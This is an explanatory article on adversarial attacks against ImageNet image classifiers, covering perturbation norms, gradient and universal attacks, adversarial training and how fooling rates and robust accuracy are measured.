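# Adversarial training of ImageNet classifiers and the measurement of robustness to generated perturbations

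## Adversarial examples, perturbation norms and adversarial training

Adversarial training makes a classifier harder to fool by training it on images that have been altered so that it misclassifies them, paired with their correct labels. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported the weakness that this method addresses. Szegedy and colleagues took photographs that AlexNet, an object-recognition network, labelled correctly, and computed barely visible changes that made the network label them as ostriches. A fairly large share of their altered images also fooled networks that they had trained separately, some of them on different data.

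Szegedy and colleagues gave the name "adversarial examples" to images altered slightly so that a classifier labels them wrongly. The term now covers any input altered in this way within a stated limit. The perturbation is the difference between the altered input and the original, and the budget, ε, is the largest perturbation size allowed. Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest perturbation that would work, without setting a budget. Most later researchers fix the budget first and then count how often an attack succeeds within it.

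### The ImageNet task

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and "ImageNet classification" nearly always refers to one task that uses part of it. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes how the organisers gathered photographs from Flickr and other search engines, had people check them, and gave each image one of 1,000 labels. Since 2012 the task has had 1,281,167 training images (between 732 and 1,300 per class), 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images. Robustness researchers usually report results on the validation images or a sample of them. Some classes are very similar, including 120 breeds of dog, so a wrong label may be close to the correct one.

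A network receives a photograph as a list of numbers. A common input size is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels, or 150,528 values, each a whole number from 0 to 255 in the stored file.

### Norms and pixel scales

A norm turns a perturbation δ, with one entry δᵢ for every value in the image, into a single size. Two norms account for nearly all the work on ImageNet:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

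The L∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest absolute change to any single value, and the L2 norm is its Euclidean length. The perturbation (3, −4, 0) has an L∞ norm of 4 and an L2 norm of 5.

The choice of norm affects what an attack looks like. An L∞ limit lets the attacker change every value in the image, but only slightly, while an L2 limit allows large changes concentrated in one place. In *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017) trained networks to produce perturbations under each norm. The L2 pattern included a bird-like shape in the top left corner, while the L∞ pattern covered the whole image and changed each pixel by the maximum allowed.

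Many programs divide pixel values by 255 before the network receives them, so the same budget appears in the literature as two different numbers.

| Budget | 0 to 255 scale | 0 to 1 scale | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 4 | 0.016 | robust ImageNet classifiers |
| L∞ | 8 | 0.031 | robust classifiers for small images |
| L∞ | 10 | 0.039 | universal perturbations |
| L∞ | 16 | 0.063 | transfer attacks |
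| L2 | 2,000 | 7.84 | universal perturbations |

The scale used to state perturbation budgets varies even within one line of research. Poursaeed and colleagues define their method for images on the 0 to 1 scale but state the L∞ budget as 10, on the 0 to 255 scale. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) gives the same budget as 10/255. On the 0 to 1 scale, ε = 10 would impose no limit, since any image could be changed into any other.

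Two comparisons give a sense of how small these budgets are. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) set limits of L∞ 10 and L2 2,000 on the 0 to 255 scale. It reports that the average validation image has an L∞ norm of about 250 and an L2 norm of about 50,000, so both limits are about 4% of the image's norm. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) kept most of its experiments to L∞ 16 or less on the same scale, because people perceive such a perturbation as slight noise, if at all.

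The size of the image gives a rough, but not exact, conversion between the norms. If all 150,528 values change by the same amount, the L2 norm is about 388 times the L∞ norm, so an L2 budget of 2,000 spread evenly comes to about 5 per value. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) make this kind of conversion in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, equating an L2 radius of 3 on the 0 to 1 scale with an L∞ radius of roughly 2 on the 0 to 255 scale.

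Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, use a linear model to explain why such small changes can cause errors. The model multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the products. If the weights have average magnitude m, an attacker who raises inputs with positive weights by ε and lowers those with negative weights by ε shifts the total by εmn. This shift grows with n, while the L∞ norm of the perturbation stays at ε. The effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same attack to work.

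### Attacks that use gradients

The trick needs a direction for each pixel, and the gradient supplies it. Training a network means lowering a loss $J(X, y)$, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to class $y$ for image $X$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, $\nabla_X J$, tells whether raising each value would raise or lower the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step of full size in the harmful direction:

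$$X^{adv} = X + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_X J(X, y_{true})\big)$$

Suppose three values in an image are 120, 250 and 3, the gradient at those values is 0.02, 0.7 and −0.001, and the L∞ budget is 10 on the 0 to 255 scale. Only the signs of the gradient matter, so the first two values go up by 10 and the third goes down by 10, which gives 130, 260 and −7. Clipping to the valid range of 0 to 255 leaves 130, 255 and 0. The perturbation is then 10, 5 and −3, with an L∞ norm of 10 and an L2 norm of about 11.6.

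On ImageNet, raising the loss of the true class often produces dull mistakes, such as one breed of sled dog for another. Kurakin and colleagues therefore proposed aiming at the class that the network considers least likely, $y_{LL}$, which for a dog might be an aeroplane. The step now lowers the loss for that class, so the sign in front of ε changes:

$$X^{adv} = X - \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_X J(X, y_{LL})\big)$$

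FGSM and this least-likely-class method are single-step attacks: they compute one gradient and trust it over the whole distance. A multi-step attack takes shorter steps and computes a new gradient after each. Its standard form is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the basis of adversarial training:

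$$X_{t+1} = \Pi\big(X_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_X J(X_t, y_{true}))\big)$$

Here α is the step size and Π, the projection, moves the result back to the nearest image within the budget. For an L∞ budget, projection is just clipping. The formula that Kurakin and colleagues give enforces the budget and the pixel range together, for each value $X$ of the original and $X'$ of the altered image:

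$$\min\{255,\; X+\epsilon,\; \max\{0,\; X-\epsilon,\; X'\}\}$$

With steps of 4, the value 120 in the example would go to 124, 128 and then 132, which clipping reduces to 130. If the gradient changed sign after one of these steps, the value would move back toward 120, which cannot happen with a single step. PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget rather than from the original image. Without the random start, it is the same as the basic iterative method of Kurakin and colleagues, also known as I-FGSM.

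None of these procedures is sure to succeed on a given image. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports that an undefended ImageNet network had an error rate of about 63% to 69% under FGSM, for L∞ budgets from 2 to 32 on the 0 to 255 scale. The multi-step version of the least-likely-class attack caused errors on more than 99% of images.

### Kinds of attack

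Gradient attacks compute a new perturbation for every image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed that a single fixed pattern, called a universal perturbation, can change a network's predictions on most images. For each of six ImageNet networks, they computed one pattern from 10,000 training images, with an L∞ norm of 10 on the 0 to 255 scale, and added it unchanged to all 50,000 validation images. The fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted label changed, ranged from 77.8% to 93.7% across the networks. An attacker who has such a pattern can add it to a new photograph without computing another perturbation.

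An attack is also either untargeted, which means any wrong label counts as success, or targeted, which means the classifier must output a label the attacker chose beforehand. The two distinctions are independent, and Poursaeed and colleagues built attacks for all four combinations. They consider the targeted universal attack the hardest because a single pattern has to push every image into the same class.

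Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the classifier's weights and can compute its gradients, while a black-box attacker has access to neither. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides black-box attacks by what the attacker can still use. Score-based attacks use the classifier's numerical outputs, and decision-based attacks use only its final label. Transfer attacks don't query the target classifier. The attacker builds adversarial examples on another model, the surrogate, and relies on them to fool the target too.

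An attack that is strong in the white-box setting may transfer badly to other models, so its success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which model the attacker used. Wang and colleagues built perturbations on ResNet-50 for 1,000 ImageNet-style images, with an L∞ bound of 16 on the 0 to 255 scale. Ten-step I-FGSM fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of the images but Inception-v3 on only 17.7%. Single-step FGSM was weaker on ResNet-50, at 49.2%, but transferred better, fooling Inception-v3 on 32.8%. Adding momentum, which carries over part of the earlier gradients into each step, raised the multi-step attack's success rate on Inception-v3 to 37.4% without weakening it on ResNet-50.

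### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Goodfellow and colleagues trained on the average of the loss on each clean image and the loss on its FGSM version, recomputing the perturbations as the network changed. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, this reduced the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9% at an L∞ budget of 0.25, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. This budget is large, but it suits MNIST because the images are nearly black and white.

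Mądry and colleagues put the aim in a more general form. Let θ stand for the network's weights, L for the loss, and D for the distribution from which images x and labels y come:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which holds the weights fixed and searches for the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts the weights to make the loss on those perturbed images, with their correct labels, as low as possible. In practice the two steps alternate, with one attack and then one weight update for each small batch of images. Each batch needs a new attack because the previous update changed the network. The attack can use gradients, as FGSM and PGD do, or a generator, which is a second network trained to output perturbations.

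An attack returns only the best perturbation it found, so the true maximum of the inner problem may be higher. A low training loss therefore does not by itself show that the classifier is robust, because the attack may have been weak. If the inner problem were solved exactly, a loss near zero would guarantee that no perturbation within the budget could fool the classifier on the images used to compute the loss.

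Mądry and colleagues argue that PGD comes close enough to the maximum. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The runs ended at many different places, but with very similar losses and no outliers. They therefore conjecture that no attack using only gradients will do much better, though they concede that there could be isolated higher peaks that gradient methods do not find. Their images came from MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures in ten classes, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about ImageNet.

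### Why ImageNet makes it expensive

Each step of the inner attack takes a forward and a backward pass through the whole network, about as much computation as one weight update. Shafahi and colleagues therefore estimate that training with K-step PGD takes roughly K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. One ordinary run through the ImageNet training set takes about 1.28 million forward-backward passes, one per image, and a 30-step attack raises this to nearly 40 million. ImageNet images at the usual input size also have 49 times as many values as CIFAR-10 images.

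The first attempts at adversarial training on ImageNet needed hardware that few groups had. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), which first applied PGD training to ImageNet, used 53 machines. In *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019), training a mid-sized ResNet-50 with a 30-step attack took 92 hours on 64 V100 GPUs (about 5,900 GPU-hours), and training a deeper ResNet-152 took 94 hours on 128 of them (about 12,000 GPU-hours).

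The usual way to reduce computation in adversarial training is to take fewer attack steps. For ImageNet, *Generalist++* (2025) cut the attack from ten steps to three, and *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) used two, compared with ten for CIFAR-10. The four robust classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) were also trained with three steps, at L∞ 4 on the 0 to 255 scale, though their evaluation included a 100-step attack.

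ImageNet models are still a minority in the field. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports 30 of them on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, compared with 118 for CIFAR-10. Besides requiring more computation, adversarial training lowers accuracy on unperturbed images. The 30 ImageNet models average 73.1% accuracy on these images, 8.5 percentage points lower than the same architectures after ordinary training.

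## What the fooling rate counts

The fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted label changes under attack, is the standard score for universal perturbations and a common one for generators. It comes from the definition of a universal perturbation that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave. Let k(x) stand for the label that a classifier predicts for image x. A perturbation δ is universal, for a budget ε and a tolerance τ, if it meets two conditions:

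$$\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{P}_{x\sim D}\big(k(x+\delta)\neq k(x)\big)\ \ge\ 1-\tau$$

The first condition limits the size of the perturbation. The second requires the label to change on at least a fraction 1 − τ of images, so at most a fraction τ can keep their labels.

The probability in the second condition covers the whole distribution of natural images, which nobody can test. *BackWeak* (2025) notes that researchers estimate it by the fooling rate over a finite dataset. They normally use images that played no part in building the perturbation, though this makes little difference for universal perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' pattern for the network ResNet-152, with an L∞ size of 10 on the 0 to 255 scale, fooled the network on 85.4% of the 10,000 images used to build the pattern and on 84.0% of the validation images. For a rate near 80%, the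 sampling error is about 0.2 percentage points with all 50,000 validation images and about 1.3 points with a sample of 1,000.

Poursaeed and colleagues extend the definition to generators, whose perturbed image f(x) may depend on x. They define accuracy as the share of images for which k(f(x)) equals the correct class, and the fooling ratio as the share for which k(f(x)) differs from k(x). In both papers, fooling means changing the classifier's original prediction, whether or not that prediction was right. A classifier that gave every photograph the same label would have a fooling rate of 0% under any attack, and an accuracy of 0.1% on ImageNet.

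### One attack, five measures

Suppose a classifier labels 760 of 1,000 images correctly when they are clean. An attacker then perturbs all 1,000, with these results:

| Clean prediction | Prediction under attack | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | correct | 460 | |
| correct | wrong | 300 | a |
| wrong | correct | 20 | b |
| wrong | a different wrong label | 60 | c |
| wrong | the same wrong label | 160 | s |

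The same outcome gives five different scores:

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Fooling rate | (300 + 20 + 60) / 1,000 | 38% |
| Accuracy under attack | (460 + 20) / 1,000 | 48% |
| Robust accuracy | 460 / 1,000 | 46% |
| Success rate on initially correct images | 300 / 760 | 39.5% |
| Error over all images | (300 + 60 + 160) / 1,000 | 52% |

Accuracy under attack and robust accuracy differ by the 20 images that the attack corrected by accident. Robust accuracy counts these images as errors because an attacker who wanted errors would have left them unchanged, and a perturbation of zero is always within the budget. It also counts an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack tried. If a second attack caused the model to misclassify 50 of the 460 remaining images, robust accuracy would drop to 41%, while the first attack's fooling rate would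 still be 38%.

The names of these measures overlap in the literature. Dong, Fu and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, define the success rate of an untargeted attack over only the images that the classifier initially got right, which gives 39.5% here. Wang and colleagues use the same name for the share of all adversarial examples that the classifier gets wrong, which gives 52%. Papers also differ in what they mean by "fooling rate". *SAIPAS* (2025), which concerns attacks on the recognition of radar images, uses it for the success rate on images initially classified correctly. *Data-Free Adversarial Perturbations for Practical Black-Box Attack* (2020) lists "fooling rates" beside a no-perturbation baseline equal to the error rate on clean images, which implies that its fooling rates are error rates over all images.

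A quick way to tell the definitions apart is to score a perturbation of zero. The label-change rate and the success rate on initially correct images are both 0%, while the error over all images is 24% in the example. If researchers test only images that the classifier labels correctly when clean, all three measures give the same number.

### Bounds between the measures

Let A be the clean accuracy, B the accuracy under attack and F the fooling rate. With a, b and c as defined in the first table, F = a + b + c. The attack changes a share a of predictions from correct to wrong and a share b from wrong to correct, so A − B = a − b. Therefore F = (A − B) + 2b + c, which is never less than A − B.

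The upper bound comes from the fact that an image has only one correct label. If the prediction changes, the old and new labels can't both be correct, so every fooled image is an error before the attack, after it, or both times. Together:

$$A-B\ \le\ F\ \le\ (1-A)+(1-B)$$

In the example, this puts the fooling rate between 28% and 76%. The range is the error under attack, 1 − B, plus or minus the clean error. A classifier with a clean error of 1% would therefore have a fooling rate within one percentage point of its error under attack. Many ImageNet classifiers have clean errors of 20% to 30%, so their fooling rates are only a rough guide to their accuracy under attack.

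In *Universal Adversarial Training*, Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) reran the original universal attack because its inventors had not reported the accuracy of networks under it. With 5,000 training images and an L∞ budget of 10 on the 0 to 255 scale, the attack reduced VGG-16's accuracy on validation images from 70.9% to 36.0%. By the bounds above, those two accuracies are compatible with any fooling rate from 34.9% to 93.1%.

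The exact gap depends on the images that were wrong from the start. Error under attack minus the fooling rate equals s − b, the share of images that keep the same wrong label minus the share that the attack corrects. A strong attack moves nearly every image to a new label, so both terms are small. Poursaeed and colleagues report both measures for their image-dependent perturbations:

| Network | L∞ budget (0 to 255 scale) | Fooling rate | Error under attack |
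|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7 | 66.9% | 70.0% |
| VGG-16 | 10 | 80.8% | 82.3% |
| VGG-16 | 13 | 88.5% | 89.4% |
| Inception-v3 | 7 | 85.3% | 86.3% |
| Inception-v3 | 10 | 98.3% | 98.3% |

They call accuracy and the fooling ratio "highly correlated", on the assumption that the classifier is accurate on natural images. Clean accuracy can't fully explain the correlation, because VGG-16 misclassifies about 29% of clean validation images and the two measures still agree to within about 3 points. The strength of the attack matters as much. When an attack mostly fails, most of the initially misclassified images keep their wrong labels, and the gap between the fooling rate and the error rate grows toward the clean error rate. Attacks mostly fail against a well-defended classifier, so its fooling rate can be far below its error rate.

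For one attack, robust accuracy R is A − a, and similar steps give A − F ≤ R ≤ 1 − F. In the example, a fooling rate of 38% places robust accuracy between 38% and 62%. Comparing a defence's fooling rate with published robust accuracies therefore requires more than the fooling rate and the clean accuracy. The success rate S on initially correct images is more informative because it converts exactly to robust accuracy through R = A(1 − S). In the example, 76% × (1 − 0.395) gives the 46% in the table.

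### Corrected mistakes

Shafahi and colleagues object to the fooling ratio because it can rise when a perturbation corrects a misclassified image. They report accuracy instead, and say that the fooling ratio has become uncommon. The objection is sound and applies especially to universal perturbations, since one pattern added to every image will correct a few by chance. In the worked example, though, only 20 of the 380 label changes correct a mistake. Another 60 replace one wrong label with another, which leaves the number of errors unchanged. In all, 21% of the fooled images are not new errors.

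The fooling rate remains common in work on universal perturbations. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* calls it the most widely adopted metric, and *Texture Re-scalable Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (2024) describes it as the most commonly used.

Papers probably report the fooling rate partly because it needs no correct labels. Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, built universal patterns without any training images, by searching for a pattern that strongly activates many layers of the network. To decide when to stop, they added the pattern to 1,000 photographs from PASCAL VOC, a separate image collection, and waited until the fooling rate levelled off. Those photographs have no ImageNet labels, so accuracy on the 1,000 classes would have been undefined, but it was still possible to count how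 often a prediction changed. Another likely reason is that a new pattern's fooling rate can be listed in a table beside the rates from 2016.

### The targeted success rate

For targeted attacks, researchers count the images that receive the chosen label. Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification*, give the formula for a universal perturbation aimed at class t, where X is the test set and Xₜ the images that belong to class t:

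$$\text{targeted fooling rate} = \frac{\#\{x \in X\setminus X_t:\ k(x+\delta)=t\}}{|X|-|X_t|}$$

Unlike the ordinary fooling rate, this measure compares the new prediction with the target and ignores the old prediction. Leaving out Xₜ prevents the attack from getting credit for images that the classifier should label t anyway. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* defines the rate over all images instead. On ImageNet the choice hardly matters, because each class has 50 of the 50,000 validation images and can shift the result by at most about 0.1 percentage points. On a balanced set with ten classes, counting all images would give a 10% "success rate" against a perfect classifier with no perturbation. Dong and colleagues avoid the problem by picking a random wrong class as the target for each image.

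Targeted rates also depend on which class the attacker picks. With an L∞ norm of 10 on the 0 to 255 scale, Poursaeed and colleagues' universal perturbations made Inception-v3 label 74.1% of validation images "soccer ball" when that was the target, but only 61.8% "finch" when that was the target. Their average over ten randomly chosen targets was 52.0% for universal perturbations and 89.1% for image-dependent ones. A perturbation that fails to produce the target class may still change the image's label, so Weng and colleagues recommend the ordinary fooling rate as an additional score for targeted attacks.

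### Norms and random noise

At a budget of zero, every attack has a fooling rate of 0%. At L∞ 255 on the 0 to 255 scale, an attacker can replace any photograph with any other. Even a universal pattern succeeds almost completely at that budget, because if each of its values is +255 or −255, clipping turns every photograph into the same picture. An attacker can get any rate in between by choosing the budget, so a fooling rate reported without its norm and pixel scale is almost meaningless. On VGG-16, the image-dependent rate in the table above rises by more than 20 points between L∞ 7 and L∞ 13.

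The two usual budgets for universal perturbations are L∞ 10, which limits the change to each value, and L2 2,000, which limits the overall size of the perturbation. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, an L2 norm of 2,000 is a root-mean-square change of about 5.2 per value. A perturbation that changes every value by 10 has an L2 norm of about 3,880, nearly twice the L2 budget. An attacker can stay within the L2 budget by changing 400 values by 100 each and leaving the rest alone, but each of those changes is ten times the L∞ limit. Neither budget contains the other, so there is no reason to expect the same fooling rate at both.

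The average change per value that an L2 budget allows also depends on image size. For Inception-v3's input of 299 by 299 pixels, a budget of 2,000 amounts to only about 3.9 per value. Dong and colleagues tested ImageNet defences with different input sizes, so they divided the L2 norm by the square root of the number of values. Their fixed budget for attacks of increasing strength was √0.001 on the 0 to 1 scale, or about 8.1 per value on the 0 to 255 scale.

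Random noise is a useful baseline because some images lie so close to a boundary between two labels that almost any disturbance changes the prediction. *Ask, Acquire, and Attack* (2018) measured the fooling rate of noise between −10 and 10 on six ImageNet networks. The table compares those rates with the rates for the universal perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. All perturbation sizes are on the 0 to 255 pixel scale.

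| Network | Universal, L2 2,000 | Universal, L∞ 10 | Random noise, −10 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% | 12.9% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% | 12.6% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% | 8.6% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% | 8.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% | 10.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% | 9.0% |

VGG-16 has the highest universal fooling rate of the six networks under the L2 budget and the second lowest under the L∞ budget. Which of two networks is more vulnerable can therefore depend on the norm, even with the same attack algorithm.

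The noise has an average fooling rate of 10.3% across the networks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues likewise found that random vectors with an L2 norm of 2,000 fool CaffeNet on 10% of validation images. The similar sizes of the perturbations help explain the agreement. Noise spread evenly between −10 and 10 has a root-mean-square size of about 5.8, close to the 5.2 of the L2 budget. A fooling rate near 10% at these budgets is therefore hardly evidence of an attack on an undefended network.

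Direction accounts for most of the difference between random noise and an effective attack. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that a random perturbation would need an L2 norm of about 20,000 to fool the network on a typical image, ten times the 2,000 of their universal perturbations. They also drew random perturbations from a small subspace built from perturbations that fool individual images. At a norm of 2,000, a perturbation from this subspace fooled the network on nearly 38% of new images. Because the fooling rate of random noise depends on its distribution, noise is a fixed baseline only if that distribution is fixed.

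### Curves against the budget

Plotting the fooling rate against the budget ε avoids having to choose a single norm limit. If an attack finds the smallest successful perturbation for each image, the curve's value at ε is the share of images whose smallest perturbation has a norm of at most ε. The curve starts at 0% and never falls, because every perturbation allowed at a small budget is also allowed at a larger one. It crosses 50% at the median norm of these smallest perturbations.

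Dong and colleagues plot accuracy under attack instead, so their curves begin at clean accuracy and fall. For attacks that work with a fixed budget, such as FGSM, they use binary search to find the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds on each image. They argue that such curves should replace comparisons at one budget, because the ranking of two defences can change as the budget grows. On CIFAR-10, they compared ordinary PGD training with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training with a different loss. Under white-box attack, TRADES had higher accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.05 on the 0 to 1 scale (about 13 on the 0 to 255 scale) and lower accuracy at 0.15 (about 38). Both budgets are well above the usual 8, at which TRADES had 56.8% accuracy under the basic iterative method and PGD training had 48.3%.

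They also plot accuracy against the number of attack steps or queries at a fixed budget. Two defences may both end at zero accuracy, one after 10 steps and the other after 100. The second defence makes the attack slower, but its robust accuracy at that budget is no better.

Some published curves of fooling rate against norm show only the effect of rescaling one perturbation. For example, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a universal perturbation for CaffeNet at an L2 norm of 2,000, then rescaled it to measure the fooling rate at other norms. A perturbation computed separately for each norm might fool the network more often. The fooling rate of a rescaled perturbation also doesn't necessarily rise with the norm, because a larger perturbation can push an image through a region with a new label and back into one with the original label.

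### One attack gives a lower bound

An image is vulnerable at a given budget if some perturbation within that budget changes the label the classifier assigns to it. An attack can only succeed on vulnerable images, so its fooling rate can't exceed the share of images that are vulnerable. A fooling rate of 38% means that at least 38% of the test images are vulnerable, but it doesn't show how many of the others are. Running several attacks and counting an image as fooled if any of them succeeds can raise this lower bound, which is the reasoning behind AutoAttack and attacks designed for a particular defence.

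The fooling rate of a single attack can miss a large share of the vulnerable images. In Wang and colleagues' tests on ResNet-50, single-step FGSM fooled the model on only half of the images, while several multi-step attacks reached 100% within the same budget.

The original algorithm for universal perturbations stops as soon as it reaches its target fooling rate and does not search for the best pattern, which is another reason to read the rate as a minimum. At an L2 norm of 2,000 on the 0 to 255 scale, Poursaeed and colleagues' generator fooled VGG-16 more often than the original algorithm did (93.9% against 90.3%) but fooled ResNet-152 less often (79.5% against 88.5%), so neither method alone would give the best known lower bound for both networks.

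The bound also depends on how much freedom the attacker has. Let g be a generator that outputs a perturbation g(x) within the budget for each image. Then the best achievable rates satisfy:

$$\max_{\delta}\,\mathbb{P}\big(k(x+\delta)\neq k(x)\big)\ \le\ \max_{g}\,\mathbb{P}\big(k(x+g(x))\neq k(x)\big)\ \le\ \mathbb{P}\big(\text{some } \delta_x \text{ gives } k(x+\delta_x)\neq k(x)\big)$$

All perturbations have the same budget. A generator could ignore its input and always output the best universal pattern, so the best generator does at least as well as that pattern if the architecture can produce it. An attacker who optimises separately for each image could start with the generator's output and search further only where it fails, and so would do at least as well as the generator. The last term is the share of vulnerable images, which no attack can exceed.

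The gaps between the levels can be wide. The figure of 20,000 for random perturbations comes from a formula that multiplies the distance to the nearest boundary by the square root of the number of values in the image. Dividing 20,000 by that square root, about 388, gives an L2 norm of about 50 for a typical smallest perturbation, compared with 2,000 for the universal patterns. Shafahi and colleagues make a similar comparison for L∞ on the 0 to 255 scale. They note that earlier universal attacks changed each value by up to 10, while perturbations made for each image often reduce accuracy considerably with changes of up to 2.

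Measured rates need not follow this order, because real attacks fall short of the best possible ones. On VGG-16 at L∞ 10, Poursaeed and colleagues' universal perturbation had a fooling rate of 83.7%, higher than the 80.8% of their image-dependent generator, so the generator did not produce the best perturbations available to it. On VGG-19, the rates followed the expected order, with 80.1% for the universal perturbation and 84.1% for the image-dependent generator.

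In *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019) computed one pattern for each class directly from the network's weights, without optimisation or training images. Using a separate pattern for each class gives an attacker more freedom than using a single pattern for all images. Even so, their patterns fooled VGG-16 on only 46.0% of images at an L∞ norm of 10, compared with 78.3% for the single pattern of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues.

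A baseline attack that computed a new perturbation for each image reached a fooling rate of 99.4% on the same network. When Gupta and colleagues replaced the best target class for each image with an average over the other classes, the rate fell only to 96.2%. When they also ignored the network's nonlinear parts, which let them use a single pattern per class, it fell to 46.0%.

Shafahi and colleagues point out that a universal attack is a more constrained version of a per-image attack, so a classifier that withstands every per-image perturbation within a budget also withstands every universal one. A low universal fooling rate does not show that a classifier will withstand per-image attacks, even at the same budget.

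## How a network learns to generate perturbations

A gradient attack such as PGD runs a new search for every image. A generator is a network trained in advance to perturb images, so it needs only one forward pass for each new image. If the resulting perturbation fails, however, the generator cannot search further, whereas PGD can take more steps. Many generators also produce nearly the same pattern for every image, even when they take the image as input, and several later designs are meant to prevent this.

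### One training step

The method of Poursaeed and colleagues, usually called GAP after the title of their paper, produces universal and image-dependent perturbations in almost the same way. Only the generator's input differs. For a universal perturbation, the input is a fixed noise pattern the size of an image, with each value drawn once at random between 0 and 1. For an image-dependent perturbation, it is the image itself. One training step then runs as follows:

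1. The generator turns its input into a raw perturbation with one entry for every value in the image.
2. If the norm of the raw perturbation exceeds the budget ε, a scaling step shrinks it to ε.
3. The scaled perturbation is added to a training image, and clipping returns the sum to the valid pixel range.
4. The classifier under attack, whose weights stay fixed, outputs a probability for each class.
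5. A loss turns these probabilities into one number, which is low when the classifier errs.
6. The gradient of the loss runs back through the classifier, the clipping and the scaling to the generator, and only the generator's weights change.

After training on a noise pattern, the attacker can discard the generator and keep the finished perturbation, but if the training used images, the attacker keeps the generator and no longer needs the classifier.

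Poursaeed and colleagues used two generator architectures from research on translating one kind of image into another. A U-Net shrinks its input to a small grid of features and enlarges it again, with connections that copy fine detail from the shrinking half to the enlarging half. A ResNet generator also shrinks and enlarges its input, but between these steps it applies a series of residual blocks, which add corrections to their input instead of replacing it. The ResNet generator did better in most of their experiments, though they used the U-Net for universal perturbations with an L2 budget.

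With z for the input and g(z) for the raw output, the scaling step is:

$$\delta = g(z)\cdot\min\left(1,\ \frac{\epsilon}{\|g(z)\|_p}\right)$$

Suppose the raw output has three values, (4, −20, 5), on the 0 to 255 scale. Its L∞ norm is 20, so a budget of L∞ 10 gives a factor of 0.5 and a perturbation of (2, −10, 2.5). The L2 norm of the same output is 21, so a budget of L2 7 gives a factor of one third. A raw output of (3, −6, 2) is already within L∞ 10 and stays unchanged, because the factor is never greater than 1.

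PGD would instead enforce the L∞ budget by clipping each value separately, which turns (4, −20, 5) into (4, −10, 5). Scaling preserves the proportions of the raw output, but a single extreme value shrinks all the others. A generator therefore uses the full L∞ budget only if its raw values have similar magnitudes. GAP's L∞ patterns are consistent with this, since they change each pixel by the maximum allowed.

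The later clipping to the pixel range can make a perturbation smaller but never larger, so the budget still holds.

### The losses

Let $p_c$ be the probability that the classifier gives to class c for the perturbed image. The cross-entropy for that class is $-\log p_c$, which is near zero when the classifier is confident of c and grows as $p_c$ falls. GAP takes a second logarithm of this quantity:

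$$\ell_{\text{untargeted}} = -\log(-\log p_{\text{true}})$$

$$\ell_{\text{least likely}} = \log(-\log p_{LL}) \qquad\qquad \ell_{\text{targeted}} = \log(-\log p_{t})$$

The first loss, for untargeted attacks, falls as the true class becomes less probable. It is 2.25 when $p_{\text{true}}$ is 0.9 and −0.83 when it is 0.1. The second loss, also for untargeted attacks, pushes the prediction toward the least likely class, LL, as Kurakin and colleagues did. It doesn't require correct labels, because the classifier's output on the clean image determines LL. The third loss pushes the prediction for every image toward a class $t$ that the attacker chooses.

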